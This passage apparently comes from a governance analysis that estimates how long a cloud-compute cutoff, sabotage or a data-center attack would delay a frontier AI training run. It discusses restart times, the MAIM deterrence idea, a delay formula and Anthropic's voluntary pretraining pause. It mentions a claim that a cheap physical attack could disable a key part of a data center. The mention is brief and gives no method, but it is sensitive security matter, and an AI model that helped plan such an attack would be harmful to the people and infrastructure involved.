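Faster code would be especially useful on a small cluster. If agents made the program 10% faster on a cluster with a quarter of the old one's speed, the remaining work would take about 135 days instead of 148.

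### Published estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of how long a cloud cutoff would delay a frontier run. Governance papers generally say whether a developer could move, but not how long moving would take. For example, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several providers or countries. Splitting the work would be easy for many small jobs but much harder for a large pretraining run.

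*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers the similar problem of sabotage. It argues that sabotage would probably only slow an AI project down, because the developers could restart or go back to the last good version of the model. MAIM stands for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an arrangement some strategists have proposed in which states deter one another from racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

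Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, similarly argue that a developer could move training to another facility and rebuild the one it lost. Neither essay estimates the delay, which matters to their argument because a rival would gain far more from a delay of five months than from one of five days.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate is for physical damage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a visit to a data center with former special forces operators. One of them thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a facility. Asked how long it would take to get back online, the data center's security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least." According to the report, such an attack could delay a national AI project by months or even years because some parts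 have long waiting lists.

This is one person's guess about repairs. A developer with an off-site copy wouldn't have to wait for them. At the middle values, it would have another cluster working after 111 days, more than two months before the earliest repair date. But if the damaged site was one of very few large enough for the run, the repair time might be a better estimate of the delay.

### How short or long the delay could be

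A large developer that uses several providers could restart very quickly by stopping less important work on one provider's cluster and moving the interrupted run there. Anthropic, for example, uses machines from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. The long waits in the table come from developers that were adding capacity, but in an emergency a developer would have a strong reason to use machines it already had. If it had copied its checkpoint an hour before the cutoff and rehearsed the restart, it might lose only a day.

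This depends on having a suitable second cluster. The largest runs are the hardest to move, since they may already occupy the developer's biggest cluster.

A very long delay is most plausible when the reason for the cutoff also stops other providers from helping. A government order could cover all of them, or the developer's reputation could make them reluctant, as seems to have happened to Parler. If every suitable provider refused, the run might never finish. The reason for the cutoff might also lead the old provider to block access to the stored checkpoints. If the developer lost them, waiting, bring-up and tuning all took as long as the high estimates, and the new cluster ran at half the old speed, the run would finish about 384 days late.

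The high estimates might be too low. Many of the reported times come from companies that benefit from looking fast, and a developer in a hurry is more likely to make mistakes. On the other hand, a developer facing a 384-day delay would probably change its plans long before the delay ended, for example by training a smaller model.

A short delay is more plausible for a developer that has several large clusters and is cut off by only one provider. A developer that rents everything from a single company should expect to lose months.

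### Delay to the run and delay to the developer

A developer can keep making progress while one of its runs is stopped. If its researchers still have computers, they can test new methods, improve existing models through reinforcement learning, and prepare the next run. Suppose a developer has 200,000 suitable accelerators and loses the 20,000 in the reference cluster. It still has 90% of its accelerators and can decide whether the interrupted run or the other work should wait.

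It might also start again with better methods instead of finishing the old run. If it has a day-old checkpoint and a new cluster of the same speed, starting again is faster only if the new methods need less than 38/87, or about 44%, of the original computation. That would be a large improvement in four months.

A developer can make up some of the lost time if its computing power keeps growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its computing power continues to increase. The lab's next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but later milestones are delayed by less because the lab resumes with more computing power than it had when it stopped.

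In this model, progress depends on the total computing power the lab has used so far. If the lab's computing power doubles every year, and the pause teaches it nothing,

delay at a later milestone = log₂(1 + (2ᵖ − 1) / 2ᵐ) years,

where p is the length of the pause and m is the time from the start of the pause to the milestone's original date, both in years. For a four-month pause, a milestone originally due a year after the pause began arrives about 2.1 months late. One due after two years arrives about 1.1 months late. The doubling time is only an example. A cutoff would reduce the developer's computing power, so it would catch up more slowly unless it had other machines on order.

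Anthropic voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies need to slow down at this stage without stopping. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could extend it if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

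Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland don't necessarily disagree, because six weeks can be a long time in a race between companies even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

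The estimate is probably so low because research and development continue during the delay. Models can improve through work outside pretraining, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists among the weaknesses of limits on pretraining alone. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on the next stage anyway. If so, the delay would have set the company back even less.

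Repeated delays have a much larger effect in the group's model. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier AI model in their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait for every new AI model would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays add up because each AI model helps to build the next one.

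A cutoff would be more disruptive than Anthropic's voluntary delay. Anthropic postponed a run that hadn't started, so it had no half-trained model to recover and could use its machines for other work. In a cutoff, a developer would lose machines that its researchers might have used for experiments, and some of its engineers would have to stop their usual work to rebuild the run elsewhere.

If a 115-day interruption had the same proportional effect as Anthropic's six weeks, it would delay dangerous capabilities by about five to eight days. That estimate is probably too low for a cutoff, and far too low if the developer did most of its research on the machines it lost. The delay might be closer to the estimate for a developer with plenty of computers elsewhere, though its interrupted run would still finish almost four months late.
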